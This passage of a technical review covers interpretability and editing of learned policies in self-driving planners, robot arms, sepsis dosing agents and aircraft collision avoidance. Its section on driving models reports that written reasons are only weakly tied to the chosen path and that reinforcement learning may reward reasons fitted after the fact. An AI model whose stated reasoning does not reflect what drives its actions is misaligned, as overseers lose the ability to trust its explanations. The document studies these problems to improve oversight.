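The researchers tested this for the features that responded most to each change. Turning a feature up affected braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the size of a feature's response and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. How a feature responds to a scene change is therefore mostly a poor guide to what happens when someone turns it up. The image editor may have caused some of the discrepancy, since in one case it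 deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign.

A few features were more reliable. Turning up feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes used to test it, but this was the best of 340 features. It belongs to the group for fast straight driving, so someone labelling it from the scenes where it is active would probably not have called it a brake.

Finally, Gagvani and colleagues used the features to improve the planner by training a small extra network to correct the predicted score of each path. This reduced the displacement error by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. An otherwise identical network that received the raw activations instead of the features reduced the error by 2.74%, and a third version that learned its own features from scratch reduced it by 2.86%. Using the autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations therefore accounted for only about 1 centimetre of the improvement.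 The method also relied on additional training and did not switch any feature off or turn it up.

### What recordings leave out

Gagvani and colleagues state that all their tests were open-loop. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the test compares that path with the recording. The next scene also comes from the recording, regardless of the path the planner proposed. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planner's path, and the planner has to respond to the result.

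An edit could make a planner drift left by 5 centimetres per second. In tests on recordings, the car always starts where the human driver put it, in the middle of the lane. After five seconds the planned path is 25 centimetres off, and the drift adds an average displacement error of about 13 centimetres, which is easy to overlook when the typical error is 1.40 metres. On the road, the drift accumulates. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so it would cross the line after 16 seconds.

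Recordings of competent drivers rarely show the car badly placed, so a planner trained on them may never have learned to steer back as a good planner would. An open-loop test will not reveal that failure. The decision trees that copied a Pong network had the same problem until researchers let them play the game themselves.

The test also leaves out other road users. If the edited planner fails to slow down for a cyclist, the recording continues as if the planner had slowed down. A planner that safely overtakes a parked van gets a large error if the recorded driver waited behind it. Gagvani and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which the car's own past motion was enough to do well on open-loop benchmarks. An edit could damage the perception of a planner that relies on past motion without lowering its score much.

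NAVSIM is stricter because it checks whether a planned path would cause a collision or leave the road. Motzkus and Bernhard describe their result as better "closed-loop behavior", but elsewhere they call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark. In their test, the edited planner did not drive continuously through traffic that responded to it. Their results are a reason to try the edit in a simulator, but they can't show that the edited car drives safely.

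### Edits tested on moving robots

Researchers have also tested similar edits in closed loop on robot arms. Many of these robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of these models learned by imitation, like the driving planners.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes switching off features while simulated robots carried out tasks. In one model, three features accounted for nearly all of the drop in success. This is good evidence that the model depended on those features, but like the CoinRun edit, switching them off only made the robot perform worse.

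*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* reports steering robots towards a chosen style of movement. In simulation, activating neurons associated with "fast" produced movements 28% larger on average than activating those associated with "slow". On a real arm, activating the "low" neurons made the robot carry a toy penguin closer to the table, but the "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. The researchers suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movements as high and fast.

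In the speed test on the real arm, the researchers calculated the steered movements at each step but always carried out the unsteered ones, so that all the versions would receive the same images. This makes the comparison fair, but because the test was not closed-loop, it can't show whether an arm that actually moved more slowly would still put the toy on the plate.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, tried to make robots succeed more often. They took a robot model that had become unreliable because the background or the position of objects had changed, and recorded its activations during up to ten successful and ten failed attempts at each task. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart, and used its list of weights, v, as a steering direction:

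r′ = r + sα(‖r‖/‖v‖)v

Here r is a set of activations, α is the strength of the edit as a fraction of their size, and s is +1 or −1. Over 15 simulated tasks, with 150 attempts at each, the average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. Success improved on 12 of the 15 tasks. A random direction gave 44.0%, so the gain did not come from disturbing the model in general. On a real robot, successes out of 50 attempts rose from 12 to 22 for removing a memory module from a computer and from 6 to 16 for pulling out a USB connector.

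This is the best closed-loop evidence here that editing activations can improve a robot's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the researchers understood what they were changing. In five of the twelve tasks that improved, the edit worked by pushing the activations towards the side that the classifier uses to predict failure, although one would expect pushing them away to help. One of these tasks was putting milk in a basket, where success rose from 19.3% to 72.7%. Lei and colleagues chose which way to push by trial, and they suggest that each direction represents some quantity that the robot can have too much or too little of.

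An edit that works in one setting can do harm in another. The direction that helped a robot pick out a can of soup when the objects had changed places lowered its success rate from about 59% to 46% when the background had changed instead. The robot had been confusing the soup with butter in the first setting and with salad dressing in the second.

The researchers also had to choose a strength for each task by testing five options 20 times each. This is practical for tasks with groceries, but a car company could do it only in simulation, where failures at a pedestrian crossing don't hurt anyone.

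### Tracing a driver's choices to its mistakes

None of these studies examined a driver that learned by trial and error. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, did, using a much simpler agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their agent has no neural network. It sorts each situation into a category using seven measurements, such as its speed and its distance from an object, and keeps a table with the expected return of each of nine actions. After every step it updates the table:

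Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the table's entry for action a in situation s, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and α is the size of the update. The agent lost 100 points for a collision or for leaving the road, either of which ended the attempt, and 1 point for smaller faults such as touching the edge of the lane. A rule-based teacher also gave demonstrations and sometimes intervened.

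Because the researchers logged every update, they could replay the training exactly except for the changes they chose to make. In one replay they left out every "bad experience", that is, every update in which the agent hit something, left the road or committed a smaller fault. In another they kept those updates but removed the penalties. They then tested each version of the agent from 40 starting positions on a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked car and a pedestrian.

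The original agent reached the goal from 33 of the 40 positions, and the other two never reached it. But all three versions did about equally well on straight roads, single turns and a road with a parked car. On the loop without obstacles, the original succeeded 40 times, the version without bad experiences 27 times and the version without penalties 9 times. Keeping a mistake but removing its penalty can be worse than forgetting it, because the agent still learns that the action earned some reward.

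Irfan and colleagues also asked why the agent preferred one action to another at particular moments. In one case, it braked and steered left at a point where a failing version accelerated straight ahead and left the road. They traced this choice to a single update from training episode 435, in which the agent had gone straight on at that point and run off the road. The agent preferred braking by 6.14 points with that update, but preferred accelerating by 1.49 without it. When they kept the update but removed its penalty, the agent preferred braking by only 0.48.

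Of the 47 such decisions examined, 46 had a small group of bad experiences whose removal, or the removal of their penalties, made the agent choose the failing action. A single experience was enough in 25 cases. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice.

The study has several weaknesses. Bad experiences made up 14% to 32% of the updates at each stage, and the researchers did not test removing an equal number of ordinary updates, so some of the damage may come from losing so much training. Many of the agent's choices were also nearly tied, so a small change could easily alter them. When the researchers returned control from a failing version to the original agent just before a failure, the original recovered in only three of nine cases. In the other six, the handover came one to four steps before the car left the road, too late to recover.

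The replay is exact only because the agent uses a table. In a neural network, each update changes weights that affect many situations at once, so researchers would have to estimate the effect of an experience. In both cases, the method identifies the experiences that taught the agent to brake, which helps a developer decide what to change in training. Unlike a list of features, it doesn't show what the agent is responding to when it brakes.

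### Explanations for the person in the car

A safety driver has only seconds to decide whether to take over, which is too little time to inspect hundreds of features. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) tested simpler explanations in a real car on private land. The car's planner had learned from 80 hours of human driving through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour.

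The researchers replaced the planner's last layer with two new ones. The first estimates the probability of named concepts, such as "close to another vehicle" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and the second scores each path using only those estimates. A screen showed the concepts to the driver. In simulation, the car's driving performance changed by less than 1% on every measure.

The explanations corrected the driver in three situations. In one, the car kept stopping near a pick-up zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The screen showed that the car was too close to parked vehicles, and when the driver moved it away from them, it set off. In another, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, but the screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

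The third situation was the most important for safety. The car stopped for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" on the screen stayed below 1%. The driver grew uneasy and started later tests at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner lacked suitable information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate set of rules had acted as a shield and overruled it. Without the screen, the driver would have had good reason to trust the planner.

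Kenny and colleagues then showed the three situations to 120 people online. Those who saw the explanations agreed less with the driver's original, mistaken beliefs (average rating 3.37) than those who saw a generic message (5.46). The study did not test whether people would take over a car in time.

On test data, only 23% of the concepts the system reported were present, though it detected 77% of those that were. An explanation can therefore accurately describe why the car stopped and still mention a vehicle that isn't there. Such an explanation is useful to a trained driver looking for faults, but a passenger might well believe the vehicle exists.

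### Whether written reasons match the driving

Models like NVIDIA's offer an explanation in plain English, such as that the car is slowing down for a pedestrian. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on what the model writes. They stopped four models after the written reasoning, changed it and let the models continue. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the way was clear. Any change of wording can affect a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

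effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

Changing the meaning moved the path much less than blanking out the cameras did. The researchers also edited the images to remove objects cited as reasons in the models' output, and checked whether the reasoning and the path changed together. They conclude that the written reasons are only weakly connected to the driving.

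A weak response to false reasoning can be appropriate. If the text describes the way as clear but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should rely on the cameras. But a weak response does mean that the text a person reads is not what causes the car's behaviour. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, some produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. The two usually agree because they share those features.

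Reinforcement learning might strengthen the connection between a model's stated reasoning and the path it chooses. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning made the two 37% more consistent. However, a model can earn a reward for consistency by writing reasons that fit a path it would have chosen anyway. Manalu and colleagues tested a version of NVIDIA's model trained only by imitation and a later version, Alpamayo-1.5, also trained with reinforcement learning. They report the same general pattern across models.

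*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) considers comparing the text with the path while the car is moving and raising an alarm if they don't match. This is difficult because the text describes the scene ("yield to the car on the left") and the path is a list of coordinates. Such an alarm could catch a planner that outputs "stop" and keeps going, but not one that fails to detect a cyclist, outputs that the road is clear and drives on.

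## Sepsis treatment: finding and correcting unsafe advice from a dosing agent

Researchers train dosing agents on hospital records and usually have to judge them from records too. Doctors can't let an untested agent learn by trial and error on real patients, and no simulator of a patient with a severe infection is as good as the driving simulators engineers can use to test an edited planner before it carries passengers.

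The best-known of these agents recommends treatment for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors usually give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, add vasopressors, which constrict blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports hospital mortality above 40% in septic shock, the most severe form, and notes that doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

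### A table of 750 recommendations

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented an agent called the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston, keeping a fifth of them for testing. They cut each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, which served as the agent's states.

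At each step the agent chooses one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for vasopressors, which makes 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each is "none". The agent gains 100 points if the patient survives for 90 days, loses 100 if the patient dies, and gets no points at the steps before the outcome.

The agent never treated anyone. The researchers counted how often patients in state s who received action a moved to each other state s′, and turned the counts into probabilities T(s′|s, a). An algorithm then worked out the expected return of every action in every state:

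Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, V(s′) is the expected return from s′ if doctors then follow the agent's advice, and γ is 0.99. The finished policy is a table listing the action with the highest Q for each of the 750 states. On a second set of patients, it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas doctors had given them 17% of the time. It also recommended less fluid than doctors had given.

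The researchers excluded any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the records, so that the agent could not recommend treatments doctors had hardly ever tried. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the agent still recommends an action that at most 5% of patients had received.

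Records also omit things that doctors can see. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid losses missing from electronic records. Such gaps can lead an agent to recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it.

### Estimating the value of advice that nobody followed

The records show what happened to patients under their doctors' decisions, not under the agent's. To estimate how the agent would have done, Komorowski's team used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent would have recommended. Each patient's weight is

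w = Π π_agent(aₜ|sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ|sₜ)

The fraction is the agent's probability of choosing the treatment the patient received at step t, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it, and Π means that the fractions for all steps are multiplied together. The estimated value of the agent's policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns, ΣwR / Σw.

Suppose doctors gave the agent's preferred dose half the time in every state. A patient who stayed for three steps and always received that dose has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A single different dose makes the weight zero, because the agent would never have chosen it. Over 13 steps, only one patient in 8,192 would receive the agent's preferred dose every time.

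Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, measured this effect with a similar sepsis agent in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate came from a few people with unusually short stays. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice could be evaluated on only 167 patients.

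For the AI Clinician, the researchers avoided weights of zero by assuming that the agent would follow its recommendation 99% of the time and do something else 1% of the time. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single mismatch makes a patient count about 2,400 times less than a match would, other things being equal.

The published value was 84.5 for the agent and 56.9 for doctors, on 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units. A value of 84.5 implies that roughly 8% of patients would die, or fewer with discounting, while 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. There is reason to suspect this estimate, because halving deaths by adjusting two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, especially since Komorowski and colleagues also write that attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed for over a decade.

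A more obvious warning sign came from the researchers' own estimate of the value of a policy that never gives either treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model.

In reply, Komorowski and colleagues explained that the method evaluates the no-treatment policy only on untreated patients, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This answers the charge that the agent scores well by doing nothing, but doesn't show that the estimate is sound. The patients whose treatment happened to match the agent's advice could be unrepresentative in some other way, as Gottesman's 25 short-stay patients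 were.

A second piece of evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose when doses were higher or lower. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve in their own data for their agent, for a policy that chooses doses at random, and for one that never treats anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. The curves can arise because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the dose levels a policy can recommend are also much smaller than the largest doses, so a patient's distance from the recommendation mostly reflects how much the patient received.

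### Examples of doubtful advice

Some faults appeared only when researchers compared an agent's advice with medical knowledge. Gottesman's team trained an agent that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no data on very sick patients who went untreated, so it overestimated how well they would do.

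In another experiment, the agent could decide only whether to intubate a patient (put a breathing tube into the windpipe). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors performed it. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

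Jeter's team produced the example that drew the most attention. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published description and plotted its advice for one patient hour by hour. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 millimetres of mercury, the usual minimum target, but the agent recommended neither fluids nor vasopressors.

Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different agent from theirs. Jeter's team had used one-hour steps and trained on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski's team also pointed out that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, so they probably had some unusual reason for doing so. These objections are fair, and the example shows what this way of training can produce but not how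 often the published agent gave such advice.

Another of Jeter's criticisms applies directly to the original. When a patient's blood pressure collapses, vasopressors can restore it within the same four-hour step. The average for that step may then look normal, so the record appears to show a patient with normal blood pressure who received vasopressors and did well. Komorowski's team accepted that four-hour steps are coarse and called them a compromise with the available data.

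The advice also depended on arbitrary details of the set-up. Gottesman's team sorted the same patients into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The agents trained on the later groupings agreed with the first agent on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. The conflicting recommendations can't all be the best available treatment, and the records can't be used to choose reliably between them.

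The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter's team thought that rewarding only survival kept the agent from learning that low blood pressure needs prompt treatment. Komorowski's team answered that treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output have sometimes made patients less likely to survive, so an agent rewarded for better readings might harm people. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) similarly warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that rewarding only blood pressure could lead to excessive vasopressor doses.

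### Four hazards and a new penalty

Three years later, some of the AI Clinician's developers worked with safety engineers to check its advice against explicit rules. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous decisions. They then counted how often doctors had made each one in situations where it was possible:

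| Hazardous decision | Situations | Doctors' rate |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is low | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when blood pressure and pressure in the central veins are both low | 661 | 53.8% |
| The maximum fluid dose when the patient already has too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

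The AI Clinician recommended the first, second and fourth decisions less often than doctors made them. For the third, the difference was not statistically significant. Across the 984,269 recorded time points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the agent recommended 20,079, about 7% fewer. Both totals are about 2% of the time points, mainly because most patients were not in any of the four situations.

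The comparison is less favourable to the agent than it seems. Some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions were probably deliberate. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some patients were near the end of life. Festor and colleagues also mention that doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure in patients with a particular kind of brain haemorrhage. That reason can't justify an agent's advice if the agent has no information about the haemorrhage. The significance test also treated every time point as independent, although many came from the same patient, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

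To make the agent safer, the researchers changed its reward:

r′ = r − 30 if the decision meets one of the four definitions, and r′ = r otherwise

They found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was needed to change the agent's behaviour, then trained a new agent on the records. It recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than doctors had made but only 5.7% fewer than the original agent had recommended. It also recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, perhaps because this avoids the penalty for leaving low blood pressure untreated.

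More than 94% of the original total therefore remained. One likely reason is that the agent receives only a patient's state, not the exact blood pressure. If one in ten of the untreated patients in a state has dangerously low pressure, withholding treatment in that state carries an average penalty of 3 points, not 30. A shield that read the blood pressure directly could block every decision that met a definition, although someone would still have to specify what to give instead.

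Festor and colleagues conclude that the new agent is safer with little loss of performance. Its estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original agent and 0 for doctors. The new agent's score is lower partly because of the penalties themselves. If the scale still runs from −100 to 100, a score of 99.5 would mean that almost no patients die under the original agent, and 0 would mean that about half die under doctors. In the original study, 18.9% of the Boston patients died within 90 days. These estimates are too unrealistic to show that the change did no harm.

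### Retraining and editing a treatment policy

Festor corrected the unsafe advice by retraining rather than editing the model. The 2018 agent was also trained with a different algorithm, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the changes.

None of these sepsis studies edited a trained policy directly. This would be technically easy with the AI Clinician, because its policy is a table. An engineer could find a state where the advice is dangerous and overwrite that entry. Anyone could then compare the old and new tables to list every recommendation that had changed, which is not possible with an edit to a large neural network.

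Although the edit's effect on the advice would be fully known, it is hard to know whether the new entry would be better for patients. The entry would apply to every patient in that state, including those for whom the old dose was right, and estimating its effect on survival would require the same unreliable calculation as before.

Researchers can test a changed dose where a good simulator exists. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method for an agent that doses insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The method trains a second policy to earn more reward while staying close to the doses the agent gave. It can also enforce fixed rules, such as giving a set dose when blood sugar falls below a threshold. The second policy found a better sequence of doses in more than half of the test cases. These sequences show a doctor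 how the agent could have done better, but the method does not change the original agent.

### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first and sometimes add a second one, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025), trained an agent to decide each hour only whether to start vasopressin. The researchers used data from 3,608 patients in five Californian hospitals to train the agent, then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients in 227 other hospitals.

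The agent recommended vasopressin for 87% of those patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. At each point in time, patients whose treatment matched the recommendation had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital than those whose treatment did not.

OVISS has a much better evidence base than the AI Clinician because it makes a simpler decision and uses hourly data and three independent sets of records. But the result is sensitive to the researchers' choices. When they lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95, the reduction in the odds shrank from 19% to 9% and was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight.

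Unrecorded differences between patients could also account for the result. The researchers calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain all of it if the factor were linked to both following the agent's rule and surviving by a ratio of about 1.46. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have links that strong.

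Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, question whether the reward reflects what patients want. The agent lost 20 points when a patient died but gained 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell. If we ignore discounting and the other parts of the reward, the agent would gain a net 5 points from a patient whose dose fell in 25 separate hours and who then died. Murray and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a penalty for death that the smaller rewards can't outweigh.

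They also found the comparison with simple rules unconvincing. One rule was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, far later than current guidelines suggest. A threshold of 0.25 would have been a stronger rule to compare against. Taken together, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest that these drugs reduce deaths by about 5%, though the range of uncertainty includes no reduction.

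Another reason for caution is how far OVISS departed from normal practice. It recommended vasopressin for nearly three times as many patients as received it. Gottesman and colleagues advised in 2019 that learning from records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do, because there is little evidence about anything else. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the OVISS study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

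*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between two thresholds for starting vasopressin, which are when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Because the trial compares two fixed thresholds, it can show whether starting early helps on average, but not whether an agent can pick out the patients who benefit.

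The OVISS study was not prospective, and its researchers say that bedside use would first require randomised trials. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective.

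### Recovering doctors' goals as curves

If designers can't agree on a reward, they can try to infer one from what doctors do, using inverse reinforcement learning as the developers of the self-driving car with a concept screen did. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, designed a version whose results people can read. They assumed that doctors choose a treatment for the condition it will produce, so the reward depends on the patient's next state:

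r(s′) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Each x is one measurement in the next state, such as blood pressure, and each f is a curve showing how desirable the values of that measurement are. Because the curves are added together, a doctor can look at each one separately. Many earlier methods used straight lines, which can express only "higher is better" or "lower is better", so they couldn't represent the aim of keeping a temperature between 36 and 38 degrees.

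The method first learns to predict how a patient would respond to each possible treatment. It then trains a policy to imitate the doctors and a second model to distinguish the policy's decisions from the doctors'. The curves are part of this second model, and they improve as the imitation does.

Chang and colleagues tested the method in a simple sepsis simulator, using a true reward they had written. When that reward was curved, the method's curves were on average 0.282 from the true ones, compared with 0.471 for straight lines. Basing the curves on the next state also helped, since curves based on the current state had a distance of 0.358. When the true reward was made of straight lines, the straight-line version was more accurate. The test was easier than real life because the method could use the simulator to predict how patients would respond.

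On real records of patients with low blood pressure, the curves matched several clinical guidelines, while straight lines often contradicted the guidelines. That is encouraging, but nobody knows the doctors' true goals. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. If doctors withheld treatment from dying patients for reasons the records omit, the curves could wrongly suggest that low blood pressure was one of their goals.

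The same approach needs only examples of decisions, so it could in principle describe a trained agent's goals, though Chang and colleagues did not try this. A curve that assigned high reward to very low blood pressure would then be a clear warning.

### Whether doctors need reasons or trials

On one side of this dispute, Gottesman and colleagues argue that experts cannot notice errors in a policy nobody can interpret, and that doctors are right to be reluctant to follow treatments that lack clinical reasoning. They recommend checking which measurements affect the advice and asking doctors whether the patient groups make medical sense.

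Others give trials priority over explanations. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that evidence of accuracy should count for more than an explanation, because medicine has long used treatments that work for unknown reasons. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions and that thorough validation protects patients better.

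The AI Clinician gives some support to both. Its developers, Komorowski and colleagues, had called its advice "clinically interpretable" because a separate model, trained to predict when the agent would give each drug, relied mainly on sensible measurements. Jeter's team responded with an imaginary policy that follows doctors for most patients but withdraws treatment from those with many other illnesses. A list of important measurements would show that those illnesses affect the policy's decisions, but not that it withdraws treatment because of them. Komorowski's team defended the list as a general picture of what drives the decisions, but agreed that it can't explain the advice for an individual patient.

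A correct explanation would not prove that the advice is good. Raising a patient's blood pressure is a good reason for a treatment, but treatments that did so have sometimes reduced survival. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis patient as largely unknowable, so even an expert may be unable to judge the advice from the reasons alone, and only a trial can show that patients do better.

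Nobody should run a trial of an agent that leaves the sickest patients untreated. Researchers found that fault by looking at the agent's advice, and could then work out why the algorithm had produced it. Such inspection can rule out some bad agents before any patient is at risk, though it can't establish that the rest save lives. A trial measures average outcomes, so it may miss a dangerous recommendation that comes up once in several thousand patients.

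*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment, based on the AI Clinician, that tested whether explanations affect what doctors prescribe. The 24 patient scenarios included cases where the agent agreed with human doctors and cases where it did not. The suggested doses influenced what doctors prescribed, but adding a simple explanation of which measurements had mattered did not increase that influence.

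Doctors can sometimes improve on bad advice without an explanation of it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. The system estimates a patient's risk of death under 12 treatment plans using data from similar past patients. On past records it seemed better than doctors overall, but in complex cases, where doctors would most want help, it did significantly worse in two of the four types examined.

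Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Each physician saw one type of advice, and made one decision without any:

| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

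Physicians who saw a single recommendation made far better choices than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different dose, and these choices were much more likely to be good than choices further away. A few said that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. However, it also made them more likely to choose the exact treatment recommended, whether it was good or bad. The improvement over unaided decisions could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

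Telling physicians only which treatments to avoid did not work as a safety measure. When the system wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose one of the treatments it warned against fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The researchers had expected this approach to leave physicians freer to use their own judgement.

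## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs, repairs and rules outside the policy

Festor's team defined four hazardous decisions numerically, yet their retrained sepsis agent still recommended such decisions nearly 19,000 times. If a policy is a small enough network, formal verification can prove that it never makes a certain decision anywhere in a stated range of situations, or find a situation where it does. Researchers have tried many verification methods on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells a drone which way to turn when another aircraft comes near.

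### A table squeezed into 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a sequence of uncertain moves, and an algorithm computed the expected penalty for each possible advisory in every situation. The AI Clinician's table came from a similar calculation that used hospital records instead of a model of flight. ACAS Xu did not learn by trial and error, but the result is still a policy. It picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second).

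A situation consists of the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction and heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million situations and takes up 944 megabytes, which is a lot for the computer in a small drone.

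Engineers therefore trained networks to imitate the tables. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype with 45 such networks, one for each combination of a previous advisory and a range of times. Each network has about 13,000 weights, and all 45 together take up less than 3 megabytes.

The networks imitate the tables less accurately in the situations that matter most, those that require a turn. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of situations where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it was a turn. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as a mismatch. An overall accuracy figure would hide the problem because "clear of conflict" covers a large part of the table.

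### Checking every input

The networks consist mainly of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 3. Testing a million values of x would leave the values in between unchecked. A verifier can instead start with bounds that hold for the whole range. Since h₁ is between 0 and 3 and h₂ is between 0 and 2, y must be between −2 and 3. This range is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1, because its upper limit combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, and no single x produces both.

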